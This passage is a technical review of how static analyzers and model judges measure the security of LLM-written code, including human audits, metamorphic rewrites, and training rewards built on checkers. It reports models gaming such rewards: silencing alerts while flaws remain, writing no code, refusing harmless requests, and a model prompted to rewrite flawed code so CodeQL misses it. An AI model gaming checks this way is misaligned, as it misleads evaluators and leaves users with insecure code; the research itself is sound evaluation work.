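Few studies of code models compare a checker's verdicts with those of human reviewers. Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed nine studies of code generation published at leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight used static analysis tools and five included some manual inspection, but the papers rarely explained how the tools' verdicts differed from the reviewers'. One study counted a program as vulnerable if CodeQL, Bandit or a human reviewer flagged it, so every false alarm from either tool was counted as a vulnerability.

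### Three checkers and two model judges

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, ran three static analyzers, CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer, on Python programs that models wrote with and without security methods. The tasks came from BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks) and SecCodePLT+ (1,201 tasks). The table gives the percentage of GPT-4o's programs in which each checker found nothing, before and after adding PromSec, which repeatedly repairs code and rewrites the prompt.

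| Checker | BigCodeBench, without | BigCodeBench, with PromSec | SecCodePLT+, without | SecCodePLT+, with PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| Bandit | 74.8 | 74.5 | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| Bearer | 64.0 | 68.6 | 75.1 | 77.8 |

On BigCodeBench, PromSec appeared to make the code more secure when checked with Bearer, but to make no difference when checked with Bandit. With CodeQL, there appeared to be almost nothing to fix. The checkers' results also differed for methods that train the model. For Mistral-7B on the same tasks, one of four methods appeared to make the code less secure when checked with Bearer, and three did when checked with Bandit, including SVEN and SafeCoder.

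The checkers disagree partly because they look for different things. Bearer raised 200 alerts for broken or risky cryptography (CWE-327) on the 1,140 BigCodeBench programs that Qwen2.5-Coder wrote after SafeCoder training. CodeQL's score implies that it flagged only about 14 of those programs for any reason. These totals cannot show whether CodeQL missed hundreds of flaws or Bearer raised hundreds of false alarms.

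Dai and colleagues hand-labelled a random sample of the programs that Mistral-7B wrote with SVEN for SecCodePLT+. They also asked two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, to judge the same programs. The paper gives the sample size as 44, but the results for each judge add up to 42 programs, 21 insecure and 21 secure.

| Judge | Insecure programs flagged (of 21) | Secure programs flagged (of 21) |
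|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

The three checkers missed between 12 and 19 of the 21 insecure programs. The two model judges missed almost none, but only because they flagged nearly everything. Llama flagged all 42 programs, so its perfect recall is not evidence that it can distinguish insecure programs from secure ones. Qwen flagged one program for leaking sensitive information through its logs, although the program did no logging. The paper gives the models' false-positive rate as nearly 50%, but it calculates this as a share of all 42 programs. As a share of the 21 secure programs, the rate is 86% for Qwen and 100% for Llama.

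The measured improvement depends on the gap between a judge's recall and its false-alarm rate, and that gap was small for every judge. Bandit flagged 14% of the insecure programs and 10% of the secure ones. At those rates, a training method that cut the share of insecure programs from 50% to 25% would lower the share of programs Bandit flags from 11.9% to 10.7%, a change that most experiments could not distinguish from noise.

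The sample is too small to estimate any of these rates precisely. CodeQL's 2 out of 21 is consistent with a true recall between about 1% and 30%. All the programs also came from one model with one security method. Even so, a checker with high recall would be very unlikely to miss this many.

Some of the misses may be disagreements about what counts as a flaw. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a function that runs a backup script supplied by the caller and records the result. CodeQL reports nothing in the generated function, but Dai and colleagues count it as command injection because it never checks the script for malicious commands. Whether it is dangerous depends on how it is used, which the function alone does not show. It is dangerous if a web page passes visitors' input to it, but if only an administrator can call it, it does what the task required.

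### A correct total made of wrong verdicts

Firouzi and Ghafari's much larger comparison used 108 Python tasks, each designed to provoke one particular flaw, with ten programs per task. GPT-4o wrote each program, criticised it and then revised it. One reviewer read all 1,080 programs, and a second independently read one program from each task.

Semgrep's total almost matched the reviewers' (60% secure against 61%), while CodeQL's 80% looks far too lenient. The published recall and precision imply roughly these counts:

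| | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure, flagged | 227 | 143 |
| Insecure, missed | 194 | 278 |
| Secure, flagged | 210 | 71 |
| Secure, not flagged | 449 | 588 |

Semgrep's total differs from the human total by only 16 programs because its 194 misses and 210 false alarms almost cancel out, but about 404 of its verdicts are wrong. CodeQL makes fewer errors, about 349, but most of them are misses, so its total is off by about 207. An evaluator who compared only the totals would choose Semgrep, even though it is wrong more often.

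The paper's text reports that 65% of Semgrep's verdicts and 61% of CodeQL's matched the reviewers', but the counts above imply 63% and 68%, which puts CodeQL ahead. Rounding cannot explain the seven-point gap for CodeQL, so at least one of the published figures is probably wrong. Agreement is low in either version, since labelling every program secure would have matched the reviewers 61% of the time.

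Cohen's kappa, calculated from the implied counts, is about 0.22 between Semgrep and the human reviewers and 0.25 between CodeQL and the reviewers. Kappa between the two reviewers was 0.94.

Requiring Semgrep and CodeQL to agree reduced false alarms but lowered recall to 30%. When both flagged a program, it was insecure 76% of the time, compared with 52% for Semgrep alone and 67% for CodeQL alone. Neither tool flagged a program that GPT-4o often offered as secure. The program checked that a redirect stayed on one website, but an unusual address could get past the check. Because this was the right kind of defence, a tool would have had to work out that it was incomplete.

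The labels cover only the flaw each task was designed to provoke. Both tools often reported flaws of other classes, and nobody checked whether those reports were right. Some apparent false alarms may therefore be real flaws of another class, and some apparent hits may be alerts about something other than the target flaw. Such mistaken hits would mean that the tools' recall for the target class is lower than published.

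### An audit that mostly agreed with CodeQL

A third audit was much more favourable. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, tested model editing, which changes a small part of a model's weights directly instead of retraining the whole model. They scored the generated programs with CodeQL and then inspected 40 of them by hand. Their findings matched CodeQL's on 37. They found that 19 of the 20 flagged programs were insecure, as were 2 of the 20 unflagged ones.

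The false alarm was for a possible buffer overflow in a program where the value was always short enough to fit. In the published example of a miss, the flaw was the absence of a check that a memory allocation had succeeded.

Sun and colleagues report a recall of 90.5% (19 of 21) on a sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged programs. Unflagged programs were usually far more common in the full output, so misses make up a larger share of the insecure programs there than in the sample.

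The same kind of balanced sample from Firouzi and Ghafari's data would give CodeQL an apparent recall of about 68%, twice its actual 34%.

Rates within each half of the sample do not have this problem, so they can be applied to the full results. For vulnerability classes that the edits covered, the editing method with the largest average gain on LLaMA-3.1-8B raised the share of programs that CodeQL rated secure from 67.7% to 79.2%. The flagged share therefore fell by 36%, from 32.3% to 20.8%. If 95% of flagged programs and 10% of unflagged ones were insecure both before and after editing, the true insecure rate would fall by only 26%, from 37.5% to 27.7%, and CodeQL's recall would drop from 82% to 71%.

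Even this correction is uncertain, because two insecure programs out of 20 is compatible with a true share between about 1% and 32%. At the upper end, CodeQL's recall after editing would be about 44%.

### Whether fitted queries explain the difference

The audits are easier to compare by the share of flagged programs that turned out to be insecure and the share of unflagged programs that did. Sampling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged programs doesn't distort either share.

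| Audit | Checker | Insecure among flagged programs | Insecure among unflagged programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | CodeQL | 2 of 2 | 19 of 40 (48%) |
| Dai and colleagues | Bandit | 3 of 5 | 18 of 37 (49%) |
| Dai and colleagues | Bearer | 9 of 15 | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL | 67% | 32% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Semgrep | 52% | 30% |
| Sun and colleagues | CodeQL | 19 of 20 (95%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

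Chance is an unlikely explanation for the last row. If 32% of the unflagged programs had been insecure, as in Firouzi and Ghafari's data, a random sample of 20 would have contained two or fewer insecure ones only about 2% of the time.

Narrow tasks are not a sufficient explanation either. Each task in Firouzi and Ghafari's experiment also targeted one CWE entry, and the reviewers looked only for that flaw, but CodeQL still missed about two thirds of the insecure programs.

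The queries are a more promising explanation. Sun and colleagues used 41 CodeQL queries. The CodeQL team supplied 29 official ones, and 12 came from earlier benchmarks, whose creators had written them for particular test scenarios. Those creators had also inspected the queries by hand and reported one false alarm and one miss to the CodeQL team, which corrected both. Sun and colleagues used the corrected set. A query written for one scenario can include its details, such as which function's output the program must check, whereas an official query has to work for any program.

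The test programs probably helped too. Sun and colleagues used prompts that supply the imports, variable definitions and function signatures, and they discarded programs that did not compile. When a prompt includes a web request, CodeQL can treat the request as a source of untrusted data. Many of the functions in Dai and colleagues' sample may have had no such source.

The flaws in Sun and colleagues' study may also have been easier to find. GPT-4o had already criticised and revised the programs in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, which would tend to remove obvious mistakes and leave subtle ones. Sun and colleagues' models, with three to eight billion parameters, wrote their code in one pass. The studies also differed in programming language, with one using only Python and the other using Python and C or C++.

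Running only the 29 official queries on Sun and colleagues' 40 labelled programs could separate these explanations, because it would show how much the fitted queries contributed. If agreement stayed near 37 out of 40, the better explanation would be that the programs were complete or that their flaws were simpler.

The favourable audit is evidence only that CodeQL can be accurate on a fixed set of scenarios when people have fitted and corrected its queries for them. That accuracy may not carry over to a test on held-out forms of the flaw, because people fitted the queries with particular ways of writing the flaw in mind.

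### Equivalent rewriting

Human labels show how often a checker is wrong on a collection of programs, but they do not directly test whether its verdict depends on the form of the code. To test this, an auditor can take a program with a confirmed flaw that the checker flags, rewrite it as equivalent code that keeps the flaw, and run the checker again to see whether it still raises the alert, as it should.

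Cao and colleagues define the relation for checkers that trace data. Let A be a checker with fixed settings, P a program and f a path in P from untrusted data to a dangerous operation. Let T be a rewrite of one function that keeps both the path and the way other code calls the function. The test is:

if A reports f in P, then A should report f in T(P)

Software testers call this metamorphic testing. Its advantage is that testers only have to confirm that the rewrite kept the flaw, rather than judge the rewritten program from scratch. If the alert disappears after the rewrite, the checker already had a blind spot, since it would have missed the same program if someone had originally written it that way. The method can also test for false alarms, because a rewrite that keeps a secure program secure should not create an alert.

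The method can't measure a checker's overall recall because it begins with flaws the checker finds. A checker that found only one flaw in ten, but still found those flaws after every rewrite, would get a perfect score.

#### Errors that developers had already fixed

Records of past errors can help in choosing which rewrites to try. In *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2024) collected 350 errors that developers had confirmed and fixed in three Java analyzers, PMD, SpotBugs and SonarQube. Only some of these analyzers' rules concern security, and the rest cover other programming mistakes.

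The researchers traced 101 of the errors, or 29%, to language features or libraries that the analyzer did not handle. Another 21 came from rules whose specification was wrong, and 9 from rules whose code did not match a correct specification. An analyzer can therefore fail on code that uses an unsupported feature or library, even when the rule's author understood the flaw.

Of the 350 errors, 270 were false alarms and 80 were misses. These counts don't show that false alarms are more common, because users see a false alarm on the screen but notice a miss only if they already know about the flaw. Cui and colleagues then used what they had learned to design a metamorphic test, which found 12 new misses and 2 new false alarms. Developers confirmed 11 of these 14 errors. The reversal fits the idea that most misses never appear in users' reports, although a different test might have found a different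 mix.

*StaAgent* (2025) automates more of this process. Language models turn a rule's description into a program that breaks the rule, then write equivalent versions of that program. The system compares the analyzer's results on the original and the variants.

Auditors also have to decide which rewrites to include. Cui and colleagues left out some reports about SpotBugs because the developers thought no person would write the code that triggered the error. An analyzer that fails only on deliberately scrambled code may still be adequate for scoring a model that writes ordinary code.

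#### Rewriting flaws that CodeQL detects

Cao and colleagues started with confirmed vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages and kept 172 paths that CodeQL reported. For each path, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 the alert, including the source, the sink and the steps between them. They told the model to rewrite one function so that the flaw survived, the change looked like ordinary maintenance and CodeQL no longer reported the path. The model could not see CodeQL's queries or its summaries of library functions.

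The model made three separate attempts for each path, without feedback on whether earlier attempts had succeeded. One researcher audited all 514 valid rewrites, and a second checked every rewrite that no longer triggered an alert and a tenth of the rest. They confirmed by reading the code that untrusted data still reached the dangerous operation, but they did not run attacks.

CodeQL stopped reporting 26.2% of the 172 paths after at least one of the three rewrites (95% confidence interval 20.2% to 33.2%). A single rewrite hid a path from CodeQL 13.6% of the time. After three rewrites, the rate was 33% for the larger of the two groups of path-traversal flaws and 14% for the larger group of command-injection flaws, so one average would be a poor guide to a particular class.

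In a control condition, the same model refactored the same functions for readability, without seeing the alert or any mention of a vulnerability or an analyzer. CodeQL still raised the alert on all 516 rewrites, even though they changed a median of 14 lines, compared with 3 for the non-control rewrites that lost the alert. CodeQL's alerts were therefore robust to a good deal of ordinary variation in code.

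The two conditions differed both in whether the model saw the alert and in whether its goal was to make the alert disappear. A model that saw the alert and was told to repair the flaw might give results somewhere in between. Cao and colleagues also note that the three control attempts on a function usually produced much the same refactoring, so the control covered fewer forms of the code.

In each of the 70 rewrites that lost the alert, the researchers restored one operation and kept the other changes. The alert came back every time, which showed where the gap in CodeQL's analysis was. In 64 cases, the gap was inside a library call that CodeQL already modelled. Three more cases involved a library function that it did not model, and three involved its core analysis. A single gap accounted for 43 of the 70 cases, so the overall rate of lost alerts depends heavily on whether the test programs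 reach it. A later release of CodeQL also missed all 70 rewrites.

Experimenters who try a checker on a held-out form before testing a model need examples that use the same library in several slightly different ways.

Adding other analyzers recovered fewer than half of the lost alerts. Cao and colleagues ran the rewrites, unchanged, through ODGen, which also traces data, and njsscan, which matches patterns. ODGen missed 32 of 43 rewrites that CodeQL had missed, or 74%, but only 24% of those that CodeQL had caught. For njsscan, the two rates were 58% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. All three tools missed 16 of the 30 rewrites that could be compared across them. ODGen and CodeQL have separate code and lost track of the data for different internal reasons. Most of these comparisons involved path traversal, and other vulnerability classes might give different results.

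How much this matters for a trained model depends on its training. Fine-tuning on pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs does not show the model any alerts, so the control condition is the closer comparison, and its result is reassuring. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a refactoring starts from a program that CodeQL flags and keeps most of its structure, while a trained model writes a new program and may have learned to avoid the specific structure CodeQL recognises. Training that rewards a model for clean scans is more like the other condition.

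### Causes of a missing alert

A checker can also report nothing because it never properly analysed the code. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) studied this in C and C++ programs. They collected 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 fixed versions of code from 1,116 open-source projects, dating from 2016 to 2025. They ran three releases of CodeQL, three releases of the analyzer Infer and one set of 170 Semgrep rules.

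The researchers counted any sufficiently serious alert in the files changed by the repair as a prediction that the version was vulnerable. On this measure, none of the seven configurations distinguished vulnerable versions from fixed ones. Their areas under the ROC curve (AUROC) were between 0.495 and 0.526, where random guessing would score 0.5. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable version has more alerts than a randomly chosen fixed one, with ties counted as half.

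The checkers' F1 scores ranged from 0.066 to 0.478. Newer releases of CodeQL had more than double the F1 score of the oldest, but their recall and false-positive rate rose almost in parallel because they raised more alerts on both vulnerable and fixed code.

This is a harsher test than most evaluations of code models, because the vulnerable and fixed versions are nearly identical and an alert about an unrelated line counts the same in both. But it shows how easily an alert about something else can be mistaken for detection of the flaw. Tang and colleagues examined the cases where a configuration's score within one project had dropped most between years. Only 6 of 39 CodeQL findings and 2 of 620 Infer findings touched a line that the repair had changed.

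For cases with no alert, they separated several causes:

- The analysis ran, but no rule described the flaw.
- The code never reached the analysis, for example because the tool did not extract the relevant file.
- The tool had trouble reading the code or ran out of time on part of it, but still reported success. Every Semgrep run reported success, and 78.96% of the cases carried messages about parsing problems or timeouts.
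- The tool failed to capture the program at all, and the scoring treated the empty result as a clean one. Infer produced thousands of these.

When a tool reports that it couldn't parse part of the code, the absence of an alert is weaker evidence of security than it would be after a complete analysis. The tool didn't necessarily miss the flaw, since the unreadable part may have been harmless. Tang and colleagues excluded runs that visibly failed from the accuracy figures and reported them separately, so that they weren't counted as secure.

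Valid code can distort a measured improvement in the same way as broken code, for example if a trained model starts using a newer language feature that the checker cannot parse.

Generated code may also raise no alerts because the model left out the part of the program where the flaw would have been. Dai and colleagues inspected 183 programs that DeepSeek-Coder wrote with four security methods. In each case, the original program worked but was insecure, and the new one raised no alerts but no longer worked. About 143 of the new programs lacked the code related to the vulnerability, and 8 still had the flaw, which the checkers had missed. The checkers' results were usually correct for these programs, but few of the flaws had been repaired.

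An experimenter can separate many of these causes before anyone reviews the code. The checker's logs show whether it read the whole file and finished every query, and unit tests show whether the program still does its task. Adding a few programs with known flaws to each batch shows whether the analysis is running at all. Reviewers can then concentrate on working programs that the checker analysed completely and did not flag. These programs may be secure, or they may have flaws that the checker cannot detect.

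## Using one checker both to steer a model and to score it

A clean scan is harder to interpret when researchers have rewarded the model for clean scans. Take the customer lookup, and suppose the model first builds its SQL query by concatenation, so that Bandit raises an alert. At least four different programs would make the alert disappear:

| New program | Bandit | Works | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|
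| Passes the customer's name as a query parameter | No alert | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves out a closing bracket and does not parse | No alert | No | Cannot run |
| Returns an empty list without querying the database | No alert | No | Yes |
| Joins the pieces of the query from a list of strings | No alert | Yes | No |

If a program earns a reward of 1 when the checker raises no alert, all four earn it. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly strengthens whichever of the four the model already tends to write. A capable model may learn to use query parameters, while one that usually fails when it attempts a repair may learn to write programs that don't run.

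Scoring the trained model with Bandit repeats the error, because Bandit again gives all four programs the same result. The score measures how well training removed alerts, not how well it removed flaws. Lunghi and colleagues call this an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The problem is weaker when a checker only selects the training examples, as CodeQL did for SafeCoder.

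### An experiment that steers generation

Lunghi and colleagues gave models a checker's alerts while the models wrote code, then scored the programs with both checkers and independent oracles. Because they did not update the models' weights, their results show how models respond to alerts, but not what a model would learn from thousands of rewards.

One of their methods, Steering, works as follows:

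1. The model writes a Python program, and Semgrep scans it after each completed line, provided the unfinished program parses.
2. If Semgrep raises an alert, the software running the experiment deletes the flagged line and everything after it.
3. The software adds the alert to the prompt, along with a recommended fix and an instruction to follow it only if it does not conflict with the task.
4. The model continues from the remaining code. If the same alert returns, the model starts the program again.
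5. The process allows at most five of these rollbacks.

A second method, Comment, puts the alert into the code as a comment instead. The researchers compared both methods with PromSec, FDSP (run once with Bandit and once with Semgrep), and Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own code without a checker. They used two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

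Alerts can help only with flaws that the checker detects, so the researchers measured its recall on working programs that the models had written without guidance.

| Benchmark | Python tasks | Security oracle | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Security tests | 4.2% to 5.6% |
| BaxBench | 84 | Attacks on the running application | 32.4% (DeepSeek), 41.5% (Qwen2.5-72B), 87.5% (Qwen2.5-Coder-14B) |
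| RiskyPy | 73 | A language model | 80.0% to 93.8% |

On SecEvalPlus, repairing every flagged program would leave more than 94% of the insecure working programs unchanged. The 87.5% on BaxBench is seven out of only eight insecure programs.

RiskyPy includes a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a test model's solution, so the checkers' recall on RiskyPy is high by design. The checkers also flagged 76% to 90% of all working RiskyPy programs, and 39% to 52% of those flagged programs were secure.

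### More clean code without more secure code

RiskyPy is the most favourable benchmark for this kind of guidance. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to or took from the shares of all programs that were "clean" and "secure". Clean programs work and draw no alert from either checker, while secure programs work and pass the independent oracle. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change in the secure share.

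| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B: clean | Secure | DeepSeek: clean | Secure | Qwen2.5-72B: clean | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDSP (Bandit) | +27.4 | −4.1 | +43.8 | +13.7* | +27.9 | −4.1 |
| FDSP (Semgrep) | +28.8 | −4.1 | +48.4 | +9.1 | +29.7 | −4.6 |
| Comment | +24.7 | 0.0 | +12.3 | −6.8 | +28.8 | +0.5 |
| Steering | +21.9 | −2.7 | +47.0 | +11.9* | +25.1 | −4.1 |

The share of clean code rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share of secure code rose significantly in only two. The secure share fell in seven, although none of those falls is significant. The 12 comparisons leave out PromSec, which also uses Bandit but never shows the model Bandit's report. PromSec lowered the clean share for all three models, so including it would give 12 significant increases in the clean share out of 15 comparisons.

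Self-Refine raised DeepSeek's secure share by 11.0 points, also a significant gain, without using a checker. Much of the improvement from FDSP and Steering may therefore come from giving the model another chance to revise its code.

Broken programs cannot explain the gap between clean and secure code, because both measures count only working programs. For FDSP with Semgrep and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct what happened on the 73 tasks:

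| Programs | Without guidance | With FDSP (Semgrep) |
|---|---|---|
| Working, secure, no alert | 7 | 20 |
| Working, secure, alert | 16 | 0 |
| Working, insecure, no alert | 6 | 14 |
| Working, insecure, alert | 24 | 0 |
| Not working | 20 | 39 |

After guidance, the number of clean programs rose from 13 to 34, but the number of secure, working programs fell from 23 to 20. The checkers flagged 24 of the 30 insecure working programs before guidance and none of the 14 afterwards, so their recall on working programs fell from 80% to zero. Such a fall in recall makes a reduction in alerts a poor estimate of the reduction in flaws.

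Much of the increase in clean code came from removing false alarms. Without guidance, about 45% of all DeepSeek programs were working and secure but still drew an alert. With Steering, at most 25% did, and this drop accounts for at least 20 of the 47 points by which the clean share rose. Insecure working programs that drew no alert account for at most about 15 points. Lunghi and colleagues suggest that optimising against a checker can make flaws less visible, which fits some of these programs, but false alarms were a larger part of the gap here.

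GPT-5.1, the language model that judged RiskyPy programs, is not fully reliable. On a sample of 50 programs, it agreed with the study's two human experts 74% and 72% of the time (kappa about 0.46 and 0.47). On the 33 programs where the experts agreed with each other, it gave the same label 28 times. Errors like these tend to make real differences look smaller, and 73 tasks is a small test, so the test could have missed modest improvements in some of the ten non-significant results, but probably not improvements as large as most of the increases in clean code.

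### What happened to each alert

Lunghi and colleagues also traced the effect of individual Semgrep rules. For each rule that interrupted Steering, they compared the final program with the unguided program for the same task, then assigned the first label that applied:

- **Did nothing:** the rule still raises an alert, or the unguided program was already secure.
- **Broke:** the unguided program worked, but the guided one does not.
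- **Already broken:** the unguided program did not work.
- **Silenced:** the alert has gone and the program works, but it is still insecure.
- **Solved:** the alert has gone, and the program works and is secure.

The table gives the number of cases across all three benchmarks. A program counts more than once if several rules interrupted it.

| Model | Solved | Silenced | Broke | Did nothing | Already broken |
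|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 1 | 9 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 64 | 28 | 32 | 220 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 20 | 51 | 204 | 30 |

The "silenced" label does not establish that the model hid a flaw from the checker. The oracle's verdict covers the whole program, so a program also counts as silenced if the model fixed the flagged flaw but the program still has an unrelated one. Of the 57 silenced cases, 34 involve a rule that recommends a safer XML parser. Switching to that parser normally removes the weakness the rule describes, so many of those programs probably had another flaw. Someone would have to read the silenced programs to find out how often a model moved a flaw into an unflagged form.

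The researchers describe the "Broke" figures as upper bounds, but the order of the labels can also make them too low. If Steering breaks a program that was secure and working, the case counts as "Did nothing" because that label comes first. On BaxBench, the share of DeepSeek's programs that were secure and working fell by 10.3 points, or about 26 of 252 programs. By the published definitions, the "Broke" column would leave out most of that drop.

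#### Following an alert against the task

Most of the damage on BaxBench came from one Semgrep rule. The benchmark runs each web application in a container and requires the server to listen on `0.0.0.0` so that tests outside the container can reach it. Semgrep flags that address because it can expose a server to other machines. The alert may be sensible elsewhere, but following it in this benchmark breaks the application.

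Lunghi and colleagues examined 83 cases in which the rule raised an alert and the unguided application worked. The models removed the required address in 79 of them, although the prompt told them to put the task first. They usually replaced it with an address that only programs inside the same container can reach.

Attacks also fail when an application's server is unreachable, so a lower exploit rate does not necessarily mean better security. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that attackers could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that were both secure and working fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

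Models did not always remove the features that the checker flagged. Another rule flags requests to web addresses that a program determines while running, and many RiskyPy tasks require such requests. DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53% of those cases. A reward based only on alerts could make such removals more common, since it would penalise the model each time it correctly kept a flagged feature.

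### Training signals and scoring oracles

Four projects train model weights, and their training signals overlap to varying degrees with the oracle used for scoring. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) uses Bandit both to train the model and to score it. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model using CodeGuru, an analyzer from Amazon Web Services. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecCoderX, which replaces the checker with a trained flaw detector. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SRCode, in which a larger model picks out the secure parts of a program.

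Their evaluations share several benchmarks. CWEval runs the programs, CyberSecEval has its own vulnerability checker, and CodeLMSec uses CodeQL.

| Method | Training signal | Scoring oracle | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureCodeRL (Sijwali and Saha) | Bandit and functional tests | Bandit and functional tests | Complete |
| PurpCode (Liu and colleagues) | CodeGuru, unit tests and model judges | CodeGuru; in outside comparisons, CWEval, CodeLMSec and CyberSecEval | Complete for CodeGuru, no shared checker in the outside comparisons |
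| SecCoderX (Wu and colleagues) | A trained flaw detector, plus the length and structure of the code | CyberSecEval and CWEval | No shared checker |
| SRCode (Quan and colleagues) | A larger model's verdicts and a reward model, with training repairs checked by CodeQL | CWEval, CodeLMSec and CyberSecEval | Partial, because CodeLMSec uses CodeQL |
| Steering (Lunghi and colleagues) | None, but Semgrep alerts guide generation | Semgrep, Bandit and independent oracles | Complete for Semgrep, none for the independent oracles |

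#### SecureCodeRL

SecureCodeRL starts from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder and trains it on competitive programming problems. The reward is:

R = 0.6 · R_func + 0.4 · R_sec

R_sec is 1 when Bandit finds nothing and lower when it raises alerts. R_func gives partial credit for a program that parses, runs without an error, prints something and passes some of its tests. Partial credit is useful because a weak model may never pass every test, and an all-or-nothing score would then give it no functional reward to learn from.

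Bandit found no security issues in any of the programs used for evaluation, which four models generated from 20 prompts each. All four models therefore scored 100% for security, including one that had not been through reinforcement learning, so the evaluation cannot show whether the security reward had any effect.

The score is also a poor measure of the programs because most of them did not parse, including 17 of the 20 from one version of the trained model. A larger benchmark in the same paper has a similar problem. StarCoder2-7B had a higher share of clean programs than DeepSeek-6.7B (99.7% against 96.3%), although far fewer of its programs parsed (20% against about 83%).

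Sijwali and Saha used a simple pattern search for debugging, and it raised more warnings for the version whose programs parsed most often. They attribute this to that version's longer and more varied programs. They present the experiment as a pilot, and their next steps include using more analyzers or a set of known vulnerabilities.

#### PurpCode

PurpCode first teaches a model to write security reasoning that cites relevant rules. For example, when asked to load a YAML file, the model should mention input validation and choose `yaml.safe_load` over `yaml.load`. Liu and colleagues fine-tune the model only on responses that pass their oracles, then continue training it with reinforcement learning.

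CodeGuru also helped select the training prompts. The researchers built prompts about insecure code from programs in which an analyzer had confirmed a flaw, keeping 7,288 of about 92,000 candidates. Some of the rejected candidates may have contained flaws outside the analyzer's coverage, so the training data and the reward could miss the same flaws.

The model exploited the first version of the reward by writing no code. Liu and colleagues changed the reward to 1 for code that triggers no alert, 0.8 for a refusal without code, and 0 for code that triggers an alert. They kept a reward for refusals because the model should refuse some malicious requests.

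The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive. Suppose a model answers a harmless coding request eight times, with two clean programs, four flagged programs and two refusals. The mean reward is 0.45, which gives the clean programs an advantage of about 1.2, the refusals 0.8 and the flagged programs −1.0. The update therefore makes refusing this request more likely. PurpCode's training also includes questions on which needless refusals are penalised and coding tasks with unit tests, which should counteract this effect. But the reward described for secure-code tasks does not require a program to work, so a clean program that omits the requested feature can still receive the full reward.

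Outside tests are less favourable to PurpCode than its own summary, which reports leading results in cyber safety. Wang and colleagues found that 30.9% of PurpCode's programs on CWEval both worked and were secure, compared with 62.2% for QwQ 32B with SecPI. Of PurpCode's working programs, 64.1% were secure, which implies that only about 48% of all its programs worked. The two systems started from different base models, so this comparison does not measure the effect of PurpCode's training.

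### Rewards that do not come from a checker

In SecCoderX, Wu and colleagues replace the checker with an eight-billion-parameter model trained on collections of vulnerable and repaired code. They give three reasons: checkers cover a fixed set of flaws and languages, tools such as CodeQL are slow, and many checkers need a complete program when the code model has written only a function. The replacement model receives a program and the CWE entry to look for, then outputs its reasoning and a verdict on whether the program has that flaw.

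Across four detection benchmarks, this detector averages 81% recall and 59% precision. If half the functions in a benchmark are vulnerable, those figures imply that it flags about 56% of the secure ones. The benchmarks include many pairs that differ only by a small repair, so its error rates on newly generated programs could be lower. Even so, a model trained against this detector can learn to avoid being flagged without removing a flaw.

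The rest of SecCoderX's reward makes some of these shortcuts less attractive:

r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul · r_len · (1 + r_ast)

Here r_vul is 2 if the detector finds no flaw and 0 otherwise, and r_fmt is 1 for correctly formatted output. The length term, r_len, is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the untrained model's answer, −0.5 if the cut is moderately larger, and −2 otherwise. The last term, r_ast, measures structural similarity to the original program on a scale from 0 to 1.

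Repeating an insecure original earns 2 points, and a successful repair with a similarity of 0.8 earns 7.6. An empty program earns −3, so deleting the code scores lower than leaving the flaw. But the reward is computed without running the program, so a broken repair of about the right length and structure can earn as much as a working one.

Wu and colleagues also tested SafeCoder's training on the same base models. The table shows the change in the percentage of programs that each benchmark rated secure.

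| Model | SafeCoder: CyberSecEval | SafeCoder: CWEval | SecCoderX: CyberSecEval | SecCoderX: CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | +14.6 | −2.5 | +9.1 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | +7.9 | −14.1 | +6.3 | +9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +6.4 | −14.1 | +7.9 | +5.1 |

SafeCoder looked better under CyberSecEval's checker but worse when CWEval ran its programs. The programs also did less of what the tasks required. This probably explains much of the difference, because a program that fails to run cannot pass CWEval's tests.

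SecCoderX improved on both benchmarks, but its advantage is smaller when functionality is scored as well as security. The researchers average the programs' functionality scores, counting each insecure program as 0. Over the two benchmarks, this average rose by 2.0 to 3.5 points, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of about 10%. For two of the three models, the gain was larger on CyberSecEval than on CWEval, and for CodeLlama the CWEval result fell by 0.9 points. A language model scored functionality on CyberSecEval, while CWEval used unit tests, so the security oracle is not the only possible explanation for the difference between the benchmarks.

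#### Rewarding individual tokens

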